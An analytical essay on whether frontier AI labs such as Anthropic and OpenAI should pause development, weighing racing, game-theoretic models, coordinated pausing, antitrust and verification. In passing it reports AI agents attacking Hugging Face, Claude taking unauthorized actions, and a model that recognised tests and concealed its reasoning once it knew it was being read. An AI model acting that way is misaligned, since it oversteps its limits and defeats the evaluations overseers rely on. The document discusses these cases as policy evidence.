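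The evidence is against the strongest form of the marketing charge, that labs fake their fears about AI. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier labs warned that AI progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Employees may have a financial interest in their companies, but so many of them probably wouldn't sign a warning they didn't believe. A sincere warning can still be good publicity, and Amodei acknowledges that his company is accused of hype and of regulatory capture, which means seeking rules that favour it over its rivals.

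The second conclusion, that competition will determine what sincere people do, fits the evidence better. The employees' letter says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Bloom took the fate of the RSP as confirmation that such pressure would erode any commitment. Homeland Security Newswire cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent because Boeing concealed the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe an executive who sincerely believes that he has the best chance of making superintelligence turn out well, and who therefore feels he must build it first.

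Some defenders of Anthropic agree that it is racing but don't see this as a criticism. The safety researcher known as davidad wrote, in a post that Zvi quotes, that in 2026 "racing is the right move" even for someone whose aim is a good outcome for most people now alive. To discredit the mission, a critic has to show both that Anthropic is racing and that racing makes the outcome worse.

The third conclusion is meant to show this. Samin says Anthropic's participation "makes everyone fall dead sooner and with a higher probability". The argument is that a strong new competitor attracts money and talent, forces rivals to respond, and shortens the time available for safety research. Zvi adds that Anthropic need not have taken this risk, because Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company behind the leader.

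### Racing anyway and making the race faster

A simple inequality shows what the acceleration claim depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the careful lab is the one to build the decisive system, and *d* the amount by which this lowers the risk of catastrophe compared with a rival building it. Let *s* be the reduction that comes from the lab's influence on rivals and governments, and *a* the increase in risk because everyone arrives sooner. Entering the race makes the world safer only if

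*pd + s > a*

If *p* is 30 per cent, *d* is 10 percentage points and *s* is 2 points, the left side comes to 5 points. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Samin is in effect claiming that *a* is larger than the left side.

Amodei has given critics some help with *a*. In September he wrote that slowing down by a year or two, and using the time for safety work, could "greatly reduce the risk". If time is worth that much, a lab that brought the frontier forward by even a few months may have done a lot of harm. His best reply, which he gives about the 2023 pause proposal, is that extra time was worth less when models were weaker, but this defends Anthropic's early years better than its recent ones.

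Finding out whether Anthropic accelerated the field would mean comparing the world with one in which Anthropic never existed. The comparison would have to establish whether rivals released models sooner or spent more because of Claude, whether they copied Anthropic's methods, and whether its staff would have done the same work elsewhere. Zvi observes that by spring 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude Opus 4.6 were clearly at the frontier. That doesn't show that the frontier was further along than it would have been without Anthropic. Amodei concedes some acceleration but doesn't estimate how much.

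The claim that Anthropic would race anyway is easier to test, because it concerns what one company does when safety and competition conflict. If Anthropic paused at a dangerous moment and lost ground to competitors as a result, that would be strong evidence against the claim. It would be weak evidence against the charge that Anthropic accelerates the field, since a lab could speed up everyone's progress for six years and still pause in good faith in 2027. Conversely, a reckless lab far behind the leaders could race without speeding up the field much.

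Refusing to promise a pause is therefore some evidence of what Anthropic will do under pressure, but almost none of whether it sped up the race. The assurance that directly concerned acceleration was the one Bloom remembers from 2022, that Anthropic would not push the frontier, though Zvi concedes that the company may never strictly have promised this.

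## Why do labs say a pause by one company is not worth promising?

The labs' main defence against the charge of racing is that a company that stopped alone would leave the world in more danger. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, along with a call for a coordinated way to slow down or pause AI development. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that slowing down alone could backfire, according to Coinlive. OpenAI said in a report published the same week that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

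Labs give several reasons for not promising to pause alone, and these support different conclusions. One is that less careful rivals would take over, which, if true, means a lab shouldn't pause alone. Another is that nobody can define good conditions for a pause years ahead. That would be a reason not to promise a pause, but pausing might still be right if the need arose.

### Who would set the pace?

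Anthropic warned in its February 2026 policy that a pause by one lab could let the least careful developers set the pace. That would happen only if rivals were close enough to take over, were less careful than the lab that stopped, and kept going after it stopped.

Amodei said in November that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic could probably pause for three months and stay ahead of China, but it might well fall behind OpenAI.

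The labs nevertheless talk a great deal about China. Amodei objects to stopping partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers share this fear. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the worry is that China would go on to push the frontier much further itself. In September Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, dominated progress at the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up.

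If they are right, OpenAI is the company most likely to take over from Anthropic. This weakens the argument, because the second most capable lab would set the pace, and it isn't necessarily the least careful. The argument depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than OpenAI, and there is little evidence about that. In the most alarming incident of the summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Amodei says similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

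Close competition also limits what a lone pause can achieve directly. If a rival is three months behind and continues at the same pace, the leader's pause delays dangerous capabilities by about three months at most, however long it lasts. Critics who want years of extra time for safety research therefore need the pause to change what others do.

### What would the paused lab lose?

Anthropic also says that a responsible developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Part of the reason is money. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that labs recover a significant part of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors match it and margins shrink. Ball was writing about delayed releases, but a lab that stopped training would face the same problem once its current models fell behind, and eventually it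 might not be able to afford the computing power for safety research.

A lab that paused alone could also lose influence. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race in which the leader is the most credible person to propose a draw. He thinks rivals are more likely to accept a halt if they don't expect to win without one. A lab that has already fallen behind has less to offer them.

Amodei himself gives the best reply to the argument about research. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He uses this to argue for a slower pace across the industry, but a lab that had paused alone could study the same models. Experiments on an existing model also generally cost much less than training its successor.

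A pause can free people to do safety work. When Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Mathur reports that in November it began moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. But both slowdowns were partial, and Anthropic still had competitive products to pay for the work, which it might not have after a year without a new model. By then it would also face the problem it described in 2023, that some dangers may appear only in more capable systems.

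Researchers might leave a paused lab to work on the newest models elsewhere or because their shares have lost value. But many of them want the industry to slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of the employees' open letter in July. Roon, a commentator whom many take to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that next time the labs should do it "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". However, the employees who signed were worried about the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Signing was also a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause would be for someone with shares in the company.

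### Rules written too early

Karnofsky's argument is mostly about the promise to pause. In 2023 he worked with METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says a long voluntary pause was never a main aim of these policies. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, and to test practices that governments could later require.

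In Karnofsky's account, Anthropic's promise worked well when the goal was difficult but achievable. The company had to make its models resist jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its rules, from people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. That took work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without something like the policy.

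At the next level up, though, staff understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy, against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach the capabilities that called for this. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He cites a study by the research institute RAND, which concluded that the highest level of security it described was not yet possible.

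Karnofsky says this had two bad effects. The goal was so far out of reach that it no longer gave people a sense of urgency. It also put pressure on the people assessing the models. If they found that a model had crossed the line, Anthropic would have to pause or slow down, which would greatly harm the company and, in his view, do little to benefit the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

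This argument is strong against the promise Anthropic had made, but weaker against a more modest one. A lab could promise to stop for three months whenever it can't show that a model is safe, ask outsiders to examine the evidence, and then decide what to do. This is close to the temporary pause Irving describes, and a lab could write such a rule without predicting the state of politics or security in 2028.

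Assessors would be under pressure even without a promise to pause, because a company with a new model to sell would always prefer to find it safe. Using outside assessors would address this pressure more directly than removing the consequences of a bad result. Karnofsky supports outside review and says Anthropic is trying to introduce it, but the February 2026 policy required it only at a very high level of capability. He explains that the company had little experience with outside review and struggled to find reviewers who were both qualified and independent.

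GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, agrees with Karnofsky that a company should be honest about its constraints and not keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Their reaction could matter a lot, since eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and these helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

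### The grey zone

Even a well-written promise might fail in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", where a lab can no longer show that a model's risk is low but also can't show that it is high.

In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

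A cautious promise takes effect at the start of the grey zone, when the lab can no longer prove that its model is safe. Persuading a government or a sceptical rival requires proof of danger, which may come much later or not at all, so a lab that pauses before then has little to show them. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused and tried to raise the alarm in early 2026 would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. People might also be less willing to listen the next time. Karnofsky doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, and thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity.

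The reaction to Anthropic's warnings in 2026 gives him some support. According to Outlook Business, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said after the June report that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", and he linked this to its plans to go public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted that the company had reportedly filed for a public offering days earlier. Alberto recounts that when Amodei called for pacing in September, the heads of rival labs supported him, but Donald Trump refused and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

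However, in June Anthropic was asking for a pause while continuing its own work, and both Marcus and David Sacks criticised it for that. Stopping work would have answered them. It probably wouldn't have persuaded Trump, who refused because "whoever wins AI wins". Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on optimism about AI, which gives any government a reason to resist a slowdown.

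### Would stopping work as an alarm?

People who favour a pause by one company think stopping would itself change the politics. Governments can dismiss a company's warnings as marketing, but they would find it harder to dismiss a leading lab that had given up revenue because it thought its next model was too dangerous. The heads of other labs would also have to explain why they were carrying on. One proposal adds outside checks to a temporary pause like Irving's, so that others could confirm the lab had stopped.

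There is a small precedent in which one company's restraint may have helped prompt a call for government action. In 2026 Anthropic initially held back its Mythos model, which was very good at hacking, from general release. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal agency for information security, responded to Mythos by calling for a German AI safety institute. It is unclear how much of her response was due to the model's abilities and how much to Anthropic's decision to withhold it. A call for an institute is also far from a law that makes companies slow down.

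The lab would also need to explain why it was pausing. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and said only that he had not been consistently candid. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pushed for his return, and he was back within days. If a lab announced a pause without giving good evidence for it, governments and rivals might be similarly unconvinced.

The labs now have more evidence than they did when Karnofsky wrote about the grey zone in February 2026. The clearest example is the attack on Hugging Face, though Amodei admits it is easy to dismiss because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI and Anthropic still paused some of their training that summer. So the grey zone may be narrower for the risk of models acting on their own than for the weapons risk in Karnofsky's example.

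Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone to sound the alarm might one day be the best option, depending on the evidence and the political situation. His disagreement with people who want a promise is largely about who should decide, and when. Under his approach, the company decides at the last moment, when it is likely to be under the most commercial pressure. This is a weakness in his position, since he has seen how such pressure can distort a risk assessment.

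### A worked example

An example shows how these arguments trade off against each other. The numbers are only for illustration. Suppose that three labs are competing to build a decisive AI system. The careful lab has a 0.4 chance of getting there first, and if it does, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1. Its two rivals each have a 0.3 chance of being first, with a risk of 0.2. The total risk is

*0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16*

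If the careful lab stops for good and its two rivals split its share equally, each rival has a 0.5 chance of winning, and the total risk rises from 0.16 to 0.20. This is the labs' argument in its simplest form.

Now suppose the pause might work as an alarm. With probability *q* it leads to regulation that cuts the risk to 0.08, and otherwise the rivals carry on as before. Stopping breaks even when

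*0.20 × (1 − q) + 0.08 × q = 0.16*

which gives *q* = 1/3. If the chance of getting the regulation is greater than one in three, the careful lab makes the world safer by stopping. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Risk if the careful lab carries on | Break-even value of *q* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 1/3 |
| The careful lab's own risk is 0.15 | 0.18 | 1/6 |
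| Regulation cuts the risk only to 0.14 | 0.16 | 2/3 |
| The pause is short, so the lab still has a 0.3 chance of being first | 0.16 | 1/9 |
| Regulation has a 0.2 chance even without a pause | 0.144 | about 0.47 |
| The lab's good example was keeping rivals' risk down, and it rises to 0.22 when the lab stops | 0.16 | about 0.43 |

A short pause is much easier to justify than a permanent one because the lab gives up only part of its position. Even a one-in-nine chance of regulation would be enough. But the last two changes support the labs' argument. If regulation might come anyway, the pause deserves credit only for making it more likely, so in that row it has to raise the chance from 20 to about 47 per cent. A pause that people took for a false alarm might even lower the chance.

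The calculation also changes if the critics are right that the careful lab's presence adds to the danger. Suppose it had raised its rivals' risk from 0.16 to 0.20. If it stopped and their risk fell back to 0.16, the total would be 0.16, the same as if it had carried on, even with no chance of regulation. Any value in raising the alarm would then favor stopping.

This works only if stopping would undo the damage. Rivals who raised money and hired researchers in response to Anthropic would still have both after it stopped. If the careful lab's exit undid only half of the increase, the rivals' risk would be 0.18 and *q* would have to be 1/5. Even if Anthropic should never have entered the race, leaving now could therefore be a mistake.

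### Which numbers decide it?

Four quantities matter most, and nobody has measured any of them well.

The labs' argument against promising a unilateral pause depends partly on how much safer the careful lab is than the lab that would replace it. Risk reports and incident records give some indication of this, and embedded evaluators could give a better one if several labs gave them similar access. If the difference is small, the argument loses most of its force, even if the labs' other claims are true.

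The labs' argument also depends on how much a lab loses by pausing for a given time. Labs usually argue as though they would lose their place at the frontier, but that would take a longer pause than the few weeks or months many critics propose. The delays of 2026 provide some evidence about this.

The value of a pause also depends on how much competition from the careful lab speeds up its rivals, and whether they would slow down if it stopped. We would have to see a leading lab stop for a substantial period to learn much about that.

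The most important thing to estimate, and probably the hardest, is how much a pause would raise the chance of effective regulation or of rivals stopping too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety. The model's results depend on the capability gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In some cases the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it, which is the outcome the labs fear. This stops happening when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. If that holds for real companies and governments, a lone pause is worth a lot more if it convinces rivals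 of the danger than if it only shows them that the leader is afraid.

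## Would the labs stop if their rivals did?

The labs say that a pause is worth promising only if their rivals join it. If they mean this, they would stop once they were sure their rivals would too, and they have good reason to help make a joint pause happen. Critics suspect that the labs would keep racing even if their rivals stopped.

In what game theory calls an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate only if it expects the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the others do. Outsiders easily confuse the two because nobody wants to stop alone in either.

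### Two games that look alike

The standard example of an assurance game is a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will chase the hare. The economist Amartya Sen named the assurance game in the 1960s. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt to explain how states that would all prefer to avoid an arms race can end up in one, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms used it to study how cooperation gets started.

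In the summer of 2026 Axios called the labs' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well. So does an earlier one by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). They called the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party "believes it is in their interest to defect". A lab might believe this because it would gain from defecting whatever the others did, or only because it expects them to defect.

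The same doubt applies to the labs' response to the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked them all to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow, but labs that had no wish to pause would have acted the same way.

### When does pausing pay?

Suppose there are two labs, and we score each outcome for one of them by everything it cares about, including the safety of the world. As an illustration, the score is 4 if both labs pause, 3 if only this lab races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only this lab pauses.

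Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to *p* + 2. Pausing is at least as good when

*4p ≥ p + 2*

so *p* must be at least 2/3. A lab could sincerely prefer a shared pause to every other outcome, think its rival more likely than not to stop, and still decide to race.

If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2 and pausing is worth 4*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival pauses. Since *p* can't exceed 1, racing is always worth more, so the lab will race however much it trusts its rival to pause.

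A sincere concern for safety can lead a lab to give racing alone a payoff of 5, just as greed can, and so put it in a prisoner's dilemma. Felstead points out that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Such a lab would see a rival's pause as a chance to reach powerful AI first and handle it well.

| | Both pause | Lab pauses alone | Lab races alone | Both race | How likely must the rival be to pause? |
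|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | At least 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Pausing never pays |
| Assurance game with checks and a quick restart | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | At least 1/3 |
| Lab that prefers the race to a shared pause | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Pausing never pays |

A lab loses less by pausing alone if it can soon verify that its rival has kept going and can restart its own training within weeks. Its payoff might then be 1.5 instead of 0. In an assurance game, this halves how confident the lab needs to be that its rival will pause too, from 2/3 to 1/3.

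More rivals make a pause harder. If a lab has four rivals, each 90 per cent likely to stop, and they decide independently, the chance that all four stop is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. A lab that needs everyone to stop, and would pause only if the chance of that were at least 2/3, should therefore race, even though each rival is very likely to stop. If the threshold is 1/3, each rival needs to be only about 76 per cent likely to stop. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A single law that bound all four rivals might make them stop together or not at all, and a 90 per cent chance of such a law would be enough under either threshold.

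In a prisoner's dilemma, making a failed pause less harmful doesn't help, because the lab would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Verification can still help by making cheating less rewarding. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and the other lab then restarts, so that both race and each scores 2. Cheating is now worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, which is less than 4 once *d* is above 1/3. If inspectors catch two cheats in three, racing alone is worth 3 on average, as in the assurance game. A lab that pauses while its rival cheats also does better than before, because two times in three it gets to restart. It then needs only 40 per cent confidence that its rival will pause. Good enough inspection would therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game in which pausing requires fairly little trust.

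### What a willing lab would do

A lab that really faces an assurance problem wants to stop if its rivals do, so it has little reason to refuse a reciprocal pledge, which would oblige it to stop only when they have stopped. It should also be willing to pay for verification and let inspectors in, because anything that makes the labs surer of each other makes the outcome it likes best, a pause by all of them, more likely.

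However, a lab in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a shared pause to a shared race, so it should welcome an agreement that someone enforces. It won't keep one that nobody enforces. If a lab signs a pledge but resists being inspected, that is a bad sign.

Critics have most reason to worry about the lab in the last row of the table, which would rather race than have a pause that everybody kept. This lab should turn down even a perfect agreement, but it could safely sign a vague pledge if it expected at least one rival to refuse. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence that a lab wants a pause. A lab that prefers the race would reveal this by not naming the rivals or defining "stopping", or by doing nothing to get its rivals to stop.

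### What the labs have said

Hassabis has come closest to expressing the preference of a lab in an assurance game. He told Emily Chang at Davos that he would advocate a pause if every other big company were willing, and added that his "dream" had always been for the labs to collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence came near. New Savanna reprints the reply under a heading about a "CERN for AI", a reference to the European physics laboratory that many countries run together.

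He has also argued that if a moratorium stopped AI research while chips and data centres kept improving, far more people could build powerful AI on the day it ended. The few leaders who now know each other would then depend on the choices of strangers. This is a reason to doubt that a shared pause would do much good, even if every lab joined, unless it also covered chips or lasted until the safety work was done.

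Hassabis then proposed testing models before release rather than pausing. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body modelled on the private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. This would do a lot to hold every company to the same standard at release, but the tests can't show whether a rival has stopped training, so they provide only part of the assurance that a pause would need.

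Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a global pause mechanism. It said the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and safety research could catch up. Anthropic said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify what others were doing and the other developers at or near the frontier did the same. It wanted labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, one purpose of the checks was to prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown to get ahead in secret.

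This is almost exactly the position of a lab in a textbook assurance game. Fudan University in China also read it as a conditional, collective proposal that depends on effective verification. It is still short of a reciprocal pledge, because "We expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's own behaviour. Anthropic named no rivals. It acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but it left all of these open. It also accepted that no institution yet has the authority and skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. The company promised to spend the following months talking to policymakers, researchers and other labs about better options for coordination.

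TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post about Anthropic's later announcements, calls the June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals will never stop. The objection is fair, since Anthropic's condition covers every developer near the frontier in every country. But a lab that sincerely wanted a shared pause would also need a demanding condition, because a pause that left some developers out might be worse than none. It is more useful to ask whether Anthropic did anything afterwards to make the condition easier to meet.

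OpenAI published its view the day before Anthropic's, though people often describe it as a reply. Besides leaving the rules to governments, OpenAI said that decisions about the pace of innovation "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Anthropic hadn't asked for one lab to decide, so the two positions are less opposed than they sound. A government can solve an assurance problem by binding everyone at once. But a company that waits for governments can keep racing in the meantime without breaking its word, and at that point OpenAI had not said that it would stop if its rivals did.

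### The staff letter and the September plan

By the end of July, many employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other labs had endorsed a similar idea. In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. That paper defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level appear, either in one country or worldwide.

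So the employees asked for the means to slow down, which people in an assurance game need first, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, went further. Speaking for himself, he said that survival would require the labs to coordinate to slow the race. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. This put him closer to Anthropic's June position than his company's report had been.

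Amodei signed too, as did chief scientists and co-founders at several labs, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could in theory stop itself. The complaint has more force against the executives than against the staff, because an ordinary engineer can't pause a company. But competition law is one reason why chief executives who all want to slow down can't simply agree to do it.

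In September Amodei set out the general idea as a sequence of steps. Labs would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then coordinate the pace of AI. After that, the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. He argued that regulation covering every American frontier company would work best, because it would bind even those that refuse to cooperate voluntarily.

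This order makes sense for an assurance problem, because the restraint depends on the checks that come first. Anthropic also took on the part of the plan that no rival had to match. According to Amodei, it has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to do this work and will pay the firm $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Anthropic has met, at least financially, the demand that a willing lab pay for verification.

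OpenAI promised to do the same, and it has let in some evaluators. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, it has also published a measure of how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure suggests a more capable model. OpenAI suggested that such a measure could help with pacing. A shared measure would be useful because labs can't agree to slow down without some way to measure their speed, though each company would have to trust the others' figures.

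None of the three steps is itself a promise to stop if named rivals stop, though Anthropic has helped build the conditions for one. The plan is weakest on China, because Amodei asks it to cooperate while the United States continues to deny it chips. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Supporters of export controls would answer that the controls keep China from racing ahead during a pause. But a country that expects to lose from an agreement isn't likely to keep it, so the controls may make a shared pause both safer for the United States and harder to negotiate.

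### A scheme for pausing together

The labs could have borrowed an existing design. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that developers agree in advance on what to do whenever one of them discovers a dangerous model. They describe five steps:

1. Developers, or outside testers, examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
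3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes when the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

Unlike a general halt, the scheme is triggered by a particular danger and covers only models like the one that failed. That should make joining less of a sacrifice. The scheme would also help answer Karnofsky's objection that a company can't define good conditions for a pause years ahead, since the labs could revise the tests together. The idea had support at the time. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent thought that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

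Alaga and Schuett don't say how dangerous a model must be to fail an evaluation, or how alike two models must be to count as similar, and a company in a close race would have strong reason to dispute both. They want a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but one set too high would miss dangerous models. Developers also couldn't withdraw a model once they had let anyone download it, so they would have to agree not to release frontier models openly.

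Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to arrange a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to pause together. They could all hire the same auditor, under contracts that require every developer to pause if any developer's model fails the audit. Or a government could write the scheme into law. American competition law treats these arrangements very differently.

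### Would it be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

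A court that agreed to weigh the benefits might still not count safety as one of them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state prosecutors, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

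Felstead sees little risk in a pause that each lab decides on independently, because Section 1 requires an agreement. A signed pact would be the riskiest. A common auditor would be easier to defend, although one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's products. A statute requiring the labs to stop would remove most of the problem, because obeying the law isn't conspiring with competitors.

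Antitrust law most easily permits a pause by one company, which the labs say isn't worth making. Features such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating would make a shared pause credible, but they would also help a prosecutor prove an agreement. A careful lawyer would therefore steer a lab towards vague wording like Anthropic's in June, so the vagueness is weaker evidence of bad faith than it first appears.

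The law doesn't explain everything, though, because it doesn't prevent a company from admitting evaluators, asking Congress for a statute or telling the public what kind of international agreement it would support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have also opened an inquiry into how competitors may collaborate, and several submissions asked the agencies to protect cooperation on safety.

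Some conservatives suspect that the labs want protection for other reasons. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create an "AI cartel", in which regulation burdens new companies that can't afford to comply while established ones keep their positions. A shared pause would suit the leader if it froze the companies' ranking. This makes sincerity hard to test, because a lab that feared catastrophe and a lab that wanted to protect its market share might support the same agreement, though they would probably disagree about its terms. A company that cared mostly about its position would probably resist rules that hurt the leader more than its competitors, such as a pause that only the most capable models trigger.

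### Could rivals check?

The labs would need to know that their rivals had stopped, and what they had stopped doing. A halt to very large training runs would be the easiest to verify, because those runs require huge numbers of specialised chips. Governments could track the chips and inspect how companies use them. Research on better algorithms is much harder to detect, since a small team can do it with far less computing power. A company that halted its big training runs but continued this research could restart with a much stronger method.

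Evaluators embedded in the labs could see some of this. However, the labs have not given them the full, employee-level access that Amodei described, as Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi. One reason is that even a company with nothing shameful to hide has valuable secrets. A pause would make this problem worse, because the evaluators would have to reassure competitors without telling them anything that would help them.

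Even a public slowdown is currently hard to verify. Nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date of the training run whose delay Lotz reported, so a rival that wanted to slow down in response would have had to take the company's word that the delay was real.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme also depends on the tests working, and Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, gives a recent reason to worry that they may not. Outside testers found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, could tell it was being tested about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after being told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

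If models behave well because they recognise a test, a pause triggered by failed tests may never begin. The labs could instead agree to pause whenever testers can't establish that a model is safe. That rule would have applied to Astra, but it would stop work far more often, so fewer labs would sign up.

Better verification would take money and political will as much as new technology. Until it exists, a lab has good reason not to rely on its rivals' promises, but the difficulty doesn't excuse the lab from working on verification. If a lab cited the difficulty for years while spending little to reduce it, it would look less and less like one that would stop if its rivals did.

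### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Until the end of November, the labs' statements fitted an assurance game fairly well, in which each lab would stop if the others did. Amodei then wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

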